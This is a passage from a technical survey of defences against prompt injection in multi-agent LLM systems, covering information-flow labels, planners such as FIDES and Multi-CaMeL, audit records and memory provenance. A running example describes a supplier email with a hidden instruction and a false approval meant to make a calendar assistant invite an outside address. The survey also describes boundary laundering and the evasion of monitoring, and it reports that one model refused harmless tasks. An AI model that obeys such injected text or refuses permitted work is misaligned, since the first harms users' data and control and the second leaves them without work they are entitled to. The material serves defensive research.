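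A second review can remove some false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 alerts to decide which actions a filter should block, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. But using an AI reviewer carries a risk because, as *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* points out, material that contained an injection may later become evidence. Sentence (b) is still in the log, where a model that audits the incident will read it.

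### Finding risky hand-offs in advance

NeuroTaint works after an agent has acted, so it cannot prevent the invitation. Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can help a developer find dangerous paths beforehand, but it normally stops at a call to a language model because the code does not describe how the model turns its input into output.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, tried to fill this gap with a method called PRISM. They collected 8,119 pairs of prompt inputs and model outputs from real Python applications. Three models then labelled how much of each input survived, on a scale with five levels:

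| What happens to the input | Example in an inbox assistant |
| :- | :- |
| The wording survives | The model copies an address |
| The meaning survives | The model rewrites a request |
| Key points survive | The model summarises an email |
| Only a signal survives | The model labels a sender "internal" |
| Nothing visible survives | The model ignores a signature |

About 93% of the inputs affected the output, and the other 7% were fully blocked. Under PRISM, even a one-word label counts as a possible attack path.

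The researchers then predicted whether an attacker who controlled a particular input could reach a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. They tested 353 input-operation pairs. Assuming that every input reaches the operation gave an F1 of 47.5%, because only 31% of those predictions were correct. PRISM reached an F1 of 81.7%, with 72.5% precision and 93.6% recall. Most of its misses came from ordinary code that passed data along indirect routes, not from the model calls.

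In the running example, the developer could use Xu and colleagues' approach to learn that email text can pass through the summary to the invitation function, and therefore which hand-off to log in detail. The approach could not identify which email led to Monday's invitation. Its labels also come from typical inputs, and a part of an email that usually has no effect on the model's output may have one when an attacker writes it.

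### The minimum audit record

To make the example auditable, the developer has to keep six things.

| Record | What the investigator can establish |
| :- | :- |
| The email as received, with an identifier and the result of any sender check | What the supplier wrote, including hidden text |
| The summariser's exact prompt and output, with model version and settings | Which sentences survived, and in what words |
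| Links from each summary or note to the emails behind it, and the role in which the next component received it | The path through hand-offs and memory |
| The calendar assistant's full prompt, its tool calls and their results, and any permission check | What the assistant read and did, and under whose authority |
| The text of any approval request, and the user's answer | What the user agreed to |
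| The tool definitions and the state of the calendar at the time | Whether the assistant still sends the invitation when the email is removed |

Software has to record the links between a summary and its source emails. If the summariser lists its own sources, the investigator has only the model's output as evidence of where the summary came from. Even a link recorded by software shows only that an email was among the summariser's inputs. On a day with 40 emails, the investigator may have to remove each one in turn and rerun the summariser to find the one responsible.

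Storage costs depend heavily on how the developer saves the prompts. Since each prompt repeats the earlier conversation, saving every prompt in full stores the same messages again and again. If each of n turns adds m tokens, the total is

m × n(n + 1) / 2.

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a log that saves the full context at every turn contains 1,275,000 tokens after 50 turns. Saving each message once and referring to it by identifier takes 50,000 tokens, plus the identifiers. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that live systems with large or sensitive content store the text elsewhere and keep references to it in the trace. The project has not yet documented a common format for those references.

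Separate storage also lets the developer restrict who can read the text. Engineers who monitor speed and errors can use the trace without seeing anyone's email, and an investigator can get access to particular messages after an incident. The archive is still a second copy of the inbox. It is a valuable target for thieves and contains personal information about suppliers and colleagues who never chose to use the assistant.

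Deleting it early reduces that risk but can make an instruction impossible to trace to its source. If the log keeps emails for 30 days and the summariser keeps its notes for a year, an instruction that takes effect in the third month can be traced only to a note whose source email is gone. The developer could delete the email and keep a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its text. If the supplier or the mail provider later produces a copy, the developer can use the hash to check that it matches the original, but the text can't be recovered from the hash alone.

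## Trust labels and the rules for combining them

Trust labels can stop an unwanted invitation before the calendar assistant sends it. Software outside the model assigns and checks the labels, so the supplier can't remove one with clever wording.

### Two kinds of label

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have written or altered some content, and is used to keep outside text from steering the assistant's actions. In the simplest version, the label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may read the content, and is used to keep private text from reaching outsiders. The two labels are independent. A page on the supplier's website is untrusted and public, while a manager's note about salaries is trusted and confidential.

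Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the order of the integrity labels as

T ⊑ U.

The symbol ⊑ means that content may move from the label on the left to the label on the right without a check. The user's words can go into an untrusted document, but moving text out of that document does not make it trusted. Public and secret content have the same relationship, since anyone may copy a public sentence into a secret file.

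When a component combines several inputs, the software computes the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

The output of a component that received inputs x₁ to xₙ then has the label

label(output) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

Reordering or repeating the inputs does not change the result of a join. A join can never turn U back into T, no matter how many stages follow.

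A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, and the join of two labels is then the list of readers who appear on both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which the label prevents an honest mistake rather than an attack. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya, with a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is a question from Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is on both lists, so the agent may not reply to Marco without Alex's approval.

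A statement labeled trusted can still be false, because a colleague can be wrong. A colleague can also forward the supplier's email from an authenticated company account. If the developer assigns labels by sender alone, the forwarded text gets the label T, and every later step preserves that labeling error.

### The integrity policy

The basic integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based entirely on trusted inputs. Suppose the user asks the system to put the day's meetings in the calendar. A colleague has written that the staff meeting is moving to Thursday, and the developer has chosen to trust authenticated messages from colleagues. The supplier's email contains the meeting request (a), the hidden instruction (b) and the false approval (c).

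| Content or step | Labels combined | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User's request | None, label set on arrival | T |
| Colleague's email | None, label set on arrival | T |
| Supplier's email | None, label set on arrival | U |
| Summary of both emails | T ⊔ T ⊔ U (request and emails) | U |
| Proposed invitation to the outside address | T ⊔ U (request and summary) | U |
| Check before sending | The policy requires T | Blocked |

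The software blocks the invitation without having to recognise (b) as an attack. It would also stop the assistant from sharing the calendar because of (c).

But the same check blocks the Tuesday meeting and the colleague's change to Thursday, because both reach the assistant in the same summary. Another 38 emails from colleagues would not help, because under a join one untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted, even if the summary never mentions the supplier. The rule is this strict because hidden text in the supplier's email could have led the summariser to write "Friday" where the colleague wrote "Thursday", and the software cannot rule this out by reading the summary.

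The developer could have the summariser process each email in a separate run. The colleague's summary would then stay trusted until the calendar assistant read it together with the supplier's summary. After that, the assistant's decisions would be untrusted too. To keep those decisions trusted, the system has to let the assistant work with the supplier's email without reading it.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

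Microsoft researchers attempted to do this with FIDES, on which the baseline in NeuroTaint's benchmark was modelled. The central part of FIDES is a planner, a program that runs the agent step by step. At each step, the planner queries the main model, calls a tool or returns a final answer. It also keeps a label for the main model's context.

When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and software inserts the stored text when the call runs, so an agent can forward an email it has never read. Fields that would not change the context's label, such as a system-generated timestamp, stay visible.

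Some tasks depend on what the hidden text contains. For these, FIDES has a second, isolated model that can read variables but has no tools. The main model can request an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and the software enforces that form as the isolated model writes. Costa and colleagues show how this works for an email that may contain a meeting request:

1. The planner fetches the emails and stores their untrusted contents in a variable.
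2. The isolated model answers whether there is a meeting request, with yes or no as the only possible outputs.
3. The main model reads that answer.
4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the details of the event into another variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable.

The main model never reads (b) or (c). The supplier can influence its decision through one yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit of information. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a menu of eight tasks would give an attacker at most three. That single bit is still untrusted because it comes from an untrusted email, so the strict policy would block the event. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a developer can exempt answers too short to contain an instruction.

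The details from step 4 remain a risk. In Costa and colleagues' example, the participants come from the email. The policy checks the decision to create an event but not the source of its details, so the outside address from (b) could end up on the guest list. FIDES can also check each argument separately. If the developer requires a trusted guest list but accepts an untrusted date and time, the assistant can book Tuesday at 3 pm but cannot invite an address that came from the supplier.

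The formal guarantee is also limited, because FIDES tracks data that moves directly into an action but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent accepts the supplier's invitation only when a confidential meeting is cancelled, accepting it reveals the cancellation even though the agent sent no confidential text. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such cases, but rejected it because the agent could then use almost no publicly visible tools after reading something confidential.

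### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues used its 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model. If any attack in the benchmark used a field, they treated that field as untrusted everywhere, so one attack in an email body made all email bodies untrusted. For comparison, they ran a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the model's context.

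The attack counts in the table leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The completion rates come from runs without attacks and are averages across the four environments.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack even with the basic planner, but they halved the number of tasks it completed. Hidden variables raised the completion rate by about eight percentage points, so they mainly help by recovering some of the tasks lost to the checks. With the checks off, FIDES still allowed 21 attacks, because nothing prevented the main model from opening a variable and following any instructions inside.

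Results varied widely around the averages. With the checks on, the basic planner completed 20% of tasks in the Slack environment and FIDES completed 48%. In travel, the basic planner did better, with 73% against 41%, because the policy allowed many travel tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES reached 68% in travel, and its average lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points. Both models are old now, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

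Better models would not remove every failure, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

The zero in the table excludes some attacks, including those that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions. An email could still lead the isolated model to write an empty or misleading summary, and FIDES would deliver it. The experiment also left out the enforced yes-or-no answers, so the results do not measure the method in the calendar example. The researchers found these answers unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

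### From research to products

Microsoft has since built partial support for information-flow control into several products. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has it as an experimental feature that users must switch on. The agent keeps one label for its context. It checks only some of the tools that connect it to GitHub and does not yet cover other companies' tool servers. Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, has a security module that hides untrusted results in variables and can ask the user to approve an action that breaks a policy.

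Assigning labels is much of the work. GitHub's tool server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is easy to automate, but it would label a stranger's text as trusted if an employee copied it into a private repository. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for tools that don't provide them. To use it, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that computes its labels, and write or choose a policy.

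A command shell is harder to label than a calendar tool, because a short command can start other programs and open files that it never names. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, presented a shell for AI agents in November that labels commands by watching them run. Flowsh runs each command in an isolated environment, records which files it opens and sends its network traffic through a monitored proxy. The label of a command is

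label(command) = label(agent's context) ⊔ labels(files opened) ⊔ labels(servers contacted).

If the command also uses hidden variables, their labels are combined with the rest. Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command has finished and the software has checked the policy. If the check fails, the user can accept or reject all the changes together. Network requests can't be undone, so the proxy checks each one before sending it. It allows the request if the command has used only trusted inputs, or if the recipient may read everything the command has used.

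The researchers tested Flowsh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with an unrestricted shell that requested approval for every call it could not show to be safe. Flowsh made 1.2 requests per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for the other shell, and 0.4 compared with 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. It also completed fewer runs, with 88% compared with 96% on the office tasks and 68% compared with 78% on Terminal-Bench. The reduction in requests looks large partly because the comparison shell could guarantee so little about the safety of its calls. An ordinary unrestricted shell would not request approval at all, though it would also provide no protection.

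Kim and colleagues also built 19 attacks and assumed that once the model had read the attacker's text, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. With nobody available to approve exceptions, none of 40 attacks on Flowsh succeeded, compared with 3 of 39 in a standard restricted environment and all 51 in the unrestricted shell. This is stronger evidence than a test in which the model may ignore the injection.

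Without an approver, however, Flowsh completed only 59% of the office runs, and its failures were concentrated in one kind of task.

| What the task has to read | Completed with an approver | Completed without one |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Trusted data only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted and public data | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential data | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

An agent that has read both an outsider's email and a confidential file fails both conditions for sending a network request, unless the recipient is allowed to see the file. Much office work involves both kinds of data, including the running example, where a supplier's email and internal meetings end up in the same calendar.

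### Label creep

The last row of the table illustrates the main objection to trust labels. Joins only add restrictions, so labels spread from one component to the next until most actions are blocked, including harmless ones. Security researchers already knew this problem, called label creep, from conventional programs, where precise tracking can limit it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls passing labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, an output must take on the labels of everything in the model's input.

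Creep can also weaken security if the system asks the user to approve each blocked action. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as requests accumulate. A user who has approved twenty harmless calendar changes may approve the outside address as well. In 39 of the 45 attack runs that Flowsh handled with an approver, its first request concerned the attack itself, which should help. But the approver in the experiment never made a mistake, and nobody has tested whether real users would decide better with fewer requests.

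A developer might try to stop labels from spreading by arranging the agents differently. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this can work. Its simulation, published in November, involves no language model. It represents a task as a set of up to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and distributes the calls among several agents. Some calls introduce a restrictive label. Any agent that receives labelled information keeps the label for the rest of the task, with no way to remove it.

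The researchers generated over 9,000 such tasks and ran them on ten layouts. In a star, all messages pass through a central coordinator. In a ring, each agent communicates only with its two neighbours, and in a mesh every agent can reach every other directly. The other layouts were a hierarchy with managers, five random networks and an ideal network containing only the links that the task required. They measured lost utility as

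loss = tool calls that introduce or run under the restrictive label / all tool calls.

Layouts with more direct links lost less utility. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between lost utility and density, the share of possible links that exist, was as strong as −0.96. (A value of −1 would mean that a denser layout always lost less.) This is because an agent that only relays a message also picks up its label. If a coordinator passed the inbox summary to the calendar assistant, the coordinator would become untrusted too and might be unable to order a meeting room on the user's behalf. When 4 of the 20 calls introduced the label, the star lost about five percentage points more utility than the ideal network, the hierarchy four and the ring three.

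Using more agents also helped, because each agent's separate context confines some labels. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped too. But these measures add links to monitor. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

Even the ideal network lost utility, because some tool calls need labelled information. Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone cannot prevent the loss and that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. This result follows partly from the assumption that the simulated agents can never clear their memory. Nine layouts are also a small sample for a correlation, and a tool call made under a restrictive label is not necessarily blocked. The direction of the effect follows from how joins work, so it is more convincing than the exact size.

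### Passing on only the labels that matter

If the supplier's email made no difference to the summary, its label does not need to spread. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. The system first runs the model on the full context C and records its output y. It then selects C′, the part of the context with a less restrictive label, such as the trusted emails alone, and tests whether

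U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ.

U measures how well the model predicts the recorded output from a given context, and λ is the largest drop in U the developer will accept. If the smaller context passes, the system discards the first output, runs the model again on C′ and gives the new output the less restrictive label.

The second run makes the new label safe. If the colleague's email also mentions the Tuesday meeting, the system can write a new summary from that email alone, so it can't contain anything the supplier wrote. If the system only relabelled the original summary, a small but harmful change might remain.

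In tests on conversations with AI agents, the procedure found a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The baseline used the model itself to determine which label applied. The procedure identified the exact label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets.

The method does not guarantee that the user receives the best answer the full context could have produced. The new summary may leave something out, and a larger λ makes this more likely. The procedure can also miss some of the least restrictive labels that pass the test, because extra documents sometimes make the model's predictions worse. When it misses one, the system blocks more than it has to, but this does not make an attack easier. The supplier keeps a little influence, because the email affects the first output and therefore whether the smaller context passes. At most, this decides which of two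 summaries the assistant receives, and the one labelled as trusted contains none of the supplier's text.

The procedure fails where trusted text cannot replace untrusted text. If only the supplier's email mentions the meeting on Tuesday at 3 pm, a summary made without that email will omit the meeting.

### Measuring influence by degree

A system can estimate how much an input matters instead of deciding whether it matters. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this called geometric information flow. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The method considers small random changes to the numbers for one passage and calculates how much they would alter the model's probabilities for the next token. The result, in bits, estimates how much someone who saw only the output could learn about the changes.

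In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text. A plain join would only mark the recommendation as untrusted, as it would for an honest CV.

For a passage T, Štorek and colleagues prove that

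true flow ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ).

Here τ is the size of the random changes, M is a matrix describing how sensitive the output is to them, I is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee therefore applies only to very small changes around the existing text, whereas an attacker can replace a harmless email with an entirely different one. Calculating M exactly takes too much computation for large models, so the system estimates a simpler upper bound from random samples, and the guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability.

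Someone also has to decide how many bits of influence are too many. A supplier who proposes a meeting time should strongly influence the time but have no influence on the guest list. Štorek and colleagues tested the ranking of passages with a scorer that was given the injections' locations. They compared pairs of AgentDojo runs, one with a successful attack and one with a failed attack. Based on the 50 most influential tokens, the measure ranked the successful attack higher about 91% of the time, averaged over six models, compared with 84% for an older method.

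In a real system, the location of the injection is unknown, so the researchers also gave the most influential passages to a second model, which allowed or denied each action. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, then matched GPT-5.5 on two prompt-injection benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. This is useful, but it replaces the fixed rule that made labels attractive with the judgment of a model that an attacker may be able to manipulate.

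*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) identifies a more basic weakness. Measures of this kind shrink towards zero when the model is confident. If the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one probability p, its sensitivity is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Suppose hidden text leads the summariser to describe the supplier as "internal". The more confident the text makes the summariser, the less influence the measure may show. The proof is still correct, because tiny changes to the email would not alter the answer, but removing the hidden text would.

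Their own tool, Sightline, examines attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it writes. A model can attend to a passage without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate real use. It sets its threshold to miss no more than a chosen share of real influences. With that limit set to 1%, it missed about 1% on code it had never seen and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary links. In a test with an AI agent, it removed about half of the labels that came from inputs without influence, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

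Sightline has a known error rate instead of a guarantee, and that rate is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold. An attacker looking for wording that Sightline misses will produce different calls, so the 1% rate may not hold for attacks, where it matters most.

More precise tracking would also help less than the term "label creep" suggests. In the programs that Xu, Li and colleagues studied, only 12–14% of the inputs to a model had no effect on its output. Even a perfect tool could drop only those inputs' labels. It would have to keep the label from the supplier's email, because the date and time of the Tuesday meeting come from that email. The summary would therefore stay untrusted until someone decides that a supplier may propose a time.

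## Carrying trust labels across hand-offs and memory

An untrusted label protects the calendar assistant only if it arrives with the summary. Suppose a coordinating agent takes the user's request, calls the summariser and then tells the calendar assistant what to do. The coordinator's software correctly labels the summary as untrusted. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its request to the calendar assistant, which treats any agent that calls it as its user. The assistant's software therefore labels the whole request T, including the hidden instruction in sentence (b). The untrusted label is lost even though both agents followed their own rules.

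*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "boundary laundering". Its remedy, Multi-CaMeL, extends two earlier designs that separate instructions from data inside a single agent.

### From two models to a written plan

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores untrusted text in variables and shows the privileged model only the variable names, much as FIDES later did.

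Willison also warned that chaining prompts could carry an injection from one model to the next. He called his own design "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake could defeat it by letting untrusted text reach the privileged model.

As in the FIDES example, the quarantined model can still extract hostile details. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a case from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Hidden text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead.

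Google DeepMind's CaMeL system closes this gap by turning the request into a program. The privileged model plans the task by writing this program in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads any untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each result came from. Bob's address inherits the untrusted label of the notes, so a policy can require the user's approval if the address is unfamiliar. However, someone has to write and maintain these policies.

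### Why separately protected agents can still fail

CaMeL gives a single agent control-flow integrity, meaning that a plan based only on trusted information fixes which tools the agent can call and in what order. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data can select one of them but cannot add a step.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether three CaMeL agents keep this property when they work together. The user asked a coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent could read the applicant database, and a third could send Slack messages and emails. The researchers hid an injection in the database, an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent wrote the same programs with or without the injection. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the third agent. That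 agent's planner read the injection as part of its user's instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

They also prove that the problem is general. In any tree of two or more agents, at least one user request leads to a plan influenced by untrusted data, provided that at least one tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask an agent to use one tool's result in a later call. If the agent with the untrusted tool can call another agent, it can put the tool's output into that agent's instructions. If it can only report to a parent, the parent can put the report into a second request to the same agent. The proof does not show that every request has this flaw.

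Protecting each agent separately still stops attacks that have to take over an agent through its own tools. In five trials, attacks that used public data all failed to make a database agent query a private table.

### Two channels between agents

Multi-CaMeL splits each hand-off into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the message but not the contents of the variables, which its program can fetch later. The interpreter enforces two rules:

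1. The message must not depend on any tool output. If D(m) is the set of values that went into message m, and O is the set of all tool outputs, then D(m) ∩ O = ∅.
2. Variables keep their provenance and access tags when they pass to another agent.

The first rule alone gives the whole system control-flow integrity. The coordinator's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The coordinator's messages come from that plan, so the plans that other agents write from those messages also depend only on trusted information. With the second rule, one agent's policy can depend on where another agent got its data.

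In the running example, the user asks the coordinator to put the meetings from today's email in the calendar:

1. The coordinator's planner writes a program that calls the summariser, stores its answer and then calls the calendar assistant.
2. The summariser's program fetches the emails, and a quarantined model summarises them.
3. The coordinator sends the calendar assistant a fixed message, telling it to create an event for each meeting in the attached summary. The summary travels as a variable.
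4. The calendar assistant's planner reads only the message and writes a program that extracts each meeting's details and creates the events.
5. A quarantined model reads the summary and supplies the details.

Sentence (a) supplies Tuesday at 3 pm. Sentence (b) reaches only quarantined models, so it cannot add a step that invites someone to the staff meeting. As with FIDES, the outside address could still end up on a guest list taken from the summary. But under the second rule the address keeps its tag from the supplier's email, so the developer can add a policy that rejects the address.

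Sentence (c), the false approval, has an effect only if the program already contains a branch that shares the calendar when a manager has approved. In that case, (c) can trigger the branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation, because the planner included the branch.

If the planner wrote a program that only creates events, the calendar assistant cannot move the staff meeting to Thursday in response to the colleague's email, even though the email is genuine and the user would want the change.

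### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the AgentDojo benchmark so that a coordinator delegates to specialised agents, including an email agent and a calendar agent. They ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with Multi-CaMeL.

Separate protection therefore accounts for nearly all of the measured improvement. About nine attacks in 4,745 runs got past it, all through boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped these too. Multi-CaMeL allowed no successful attacks in 949 runs per model, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4% for each.

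The table shows how many of the 97 harmless tasks each model completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with separate CaMeL | Tasks completed with Multi-CaMeL |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
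| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Fable 5's figures are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with either version. On a second benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks, moving from separate CaMeL to Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by 3.2 percentage points on average.

The researchers describe the additional performance loss as modest, which is fair for Fable 5 but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.5, Multi-CaMeL reduced performance by 21 points in total and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. The reason to use it with such a model is its guarantee against attacks that are not in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

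Most of the failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had read some data. Programs can also keep running after an agent returns the wrong data. In several industrial tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the coordinator's program then used. Similarly, a summariser that could not open today's email might return yesterday's, and the calendar assistant would book yesterday's meetings.

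The guarantee covers only trees of agents that call one another as tools, not agents that share memory or exchange messages as equals. The experiments used no data policies, so they did not test whether the second rule serves its purpose. The interpreter can also miss a dependency that runs through a condition. Suppose a program changes a value only if an email mentions a manager. If the email doesn't, the value stays the same and can keep its trusted label, even though the unchanged value now reveals that the email didn't mention a manager. That value could enter a message and break the first rule.

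ELBA, the system described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), lets agents work without fixing the whole plan in advance. Its agents write programs in Haskell, a language whose types can specify which actions a program may take. Before a program can run, ELBA checks its type and rejects it if the type does not fit the policy. An agent can read a result and then call a subagent to decide the next step. The subagent is bound by the same policy, which the parent can make stricter but cannot relax. A subagent can keep its tools after reading untrusted data because ELBA checks the labels at each action.

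On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a worst case in which subagents carried out every injection they read. ELBA still resisted all 735 injections with each of four models, compared with 425 to 621 when its policies were off. It completed 40–48% of the attacked tasks with policies on and 67–76% with them off. Replanning therefore recovers some of the tasks that CaMeL fails to complete, but a strict policy still blocks legitimate work.

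### Risk labels that depend on a model

SafeFlow (Dai, Ying and colleagues, July 2026) labels risks instead of trust. It targets harmful goals that agents divide into harmless-looking steps. For example, one agent might read a private file, a second rewrite it and a third email it to an outsider.

The standard version of SafeFlow has seven labels. Two mark sensitive sources (private data and credentials), four mark consequential actions (sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands and making destructive changes), and one marks attempts to override the planner. SafeFlow builds a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states, and copies the labels along the graph's links, even when an agent summarises or rewrites something. It holds back consequential actions until it has checked the whole workflow. It releases an action only if the task needs it, the target is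 authorised and no forbidden path leads to it.

If the calendar assistant tried to send private meeting notes to the supplier, SafeFlow could trace the notes through a summary to the sharing function. It would hold the action and then block it, even if each step had looked reasonable to the agent that took it.

Several steps in this process depend on a language model.

| Decision | How SafeFlow makes it |
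| :- | :- |
| Which risks the original request contains | Word patterns, tool information and a language model |
| How to divide the task among agents | A language model |
| Which earlier evidence matters at a given step | A language model |
| Whether a tool sends data outside or runs code | A fixed list of tool types |
| Where to copy labels, and when to release an action | Fixed rules |

SafeFlow's rules always produce the same result for the same records, but the records can differ between runs, so SafeFlow cannot guarantee that it will block a forbidden flow. If the model fails to identify the notes as private, the rules have no path to block. The model cannot clear a label or release an action on its own, which limits the damage from a manipulated explanation. Multi-CaMeL calculates its labels from the program's code, so its guarantee does not depend on a model identifying anything as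 dangerous.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks. It reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 94–97% to 89–92%. Attacks designed to hide the risk from SafeFlow succeeded 22.7% of the time. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. These success rates are not comparable with Multi-CaMeL's zero, because some of the tasks begin with a harmful request from the user, whom Multi-CaMeL trusts by design.

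In a comparison that isolated the effect of carrying labels between agents, letting only three of the seven labels cross a hand-off raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 22.8%. In another test, which resembles sentence (c), targeting the model that reconstructs the evidence with text containing a false authorisation raised the rate from 12.7% to 15.4%.

SafeFlow can also fail when the graph lacks a link, because reading a file and sending an email then look unrelated. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) addresses this by recording sensitive values at tools and interfaces that its own software controls. If an agent looks up a phone number in the user's contacts, the software can later recognise the number in a calendar note, whatever the second agent reports about its source, and it never bases enforcement on such reports. But a value that passes through an unmonitored tool leaves no record.

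### Labels that outlast a session

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that a planner such as FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run. If the summariser saves a note about the supplier today and reads it next month, the new run has no record that the note came from an outsider. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry itself, so anything derived from the supplier's email stays labelled external in later sessions. Confidentiality needs a similar record, and Zhou and Zhang describe a system called GAAP that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

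The system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) sets a memory's trust level when an agent writes it, based on the channel the content came through. What the user types gets a higher level than web pages, tool outputs and text from other agents. A writer can declare a level lower than its own but not higher. The software can apply this rule without judging the content.

The label has to be in place before a model rewrites the content. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering by provenance fails once a summariser has hidden the source. In one test with a small model, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded, but the laundering rate was 99.0%, meaning that the summaries almost always rewrote outside content in a form with more authority. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the memory has not yet caused harm. The study also found that, without reliable provenance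 in memory, a check before each action blocked both attacks and actions the user had confirmed.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured what happens when poisoned content reaches memory through a trusted tool. The memory system stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses, and updates it with each new observation. An observation's reliability is

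r = min(provenance, content).

Provenance is the trust given to the channel, and content scores how confident the wording sounds. Using the minimum of the two matters because attackers control the wording. When Singh phrased false claims confidently, the content score averaged 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged claims.

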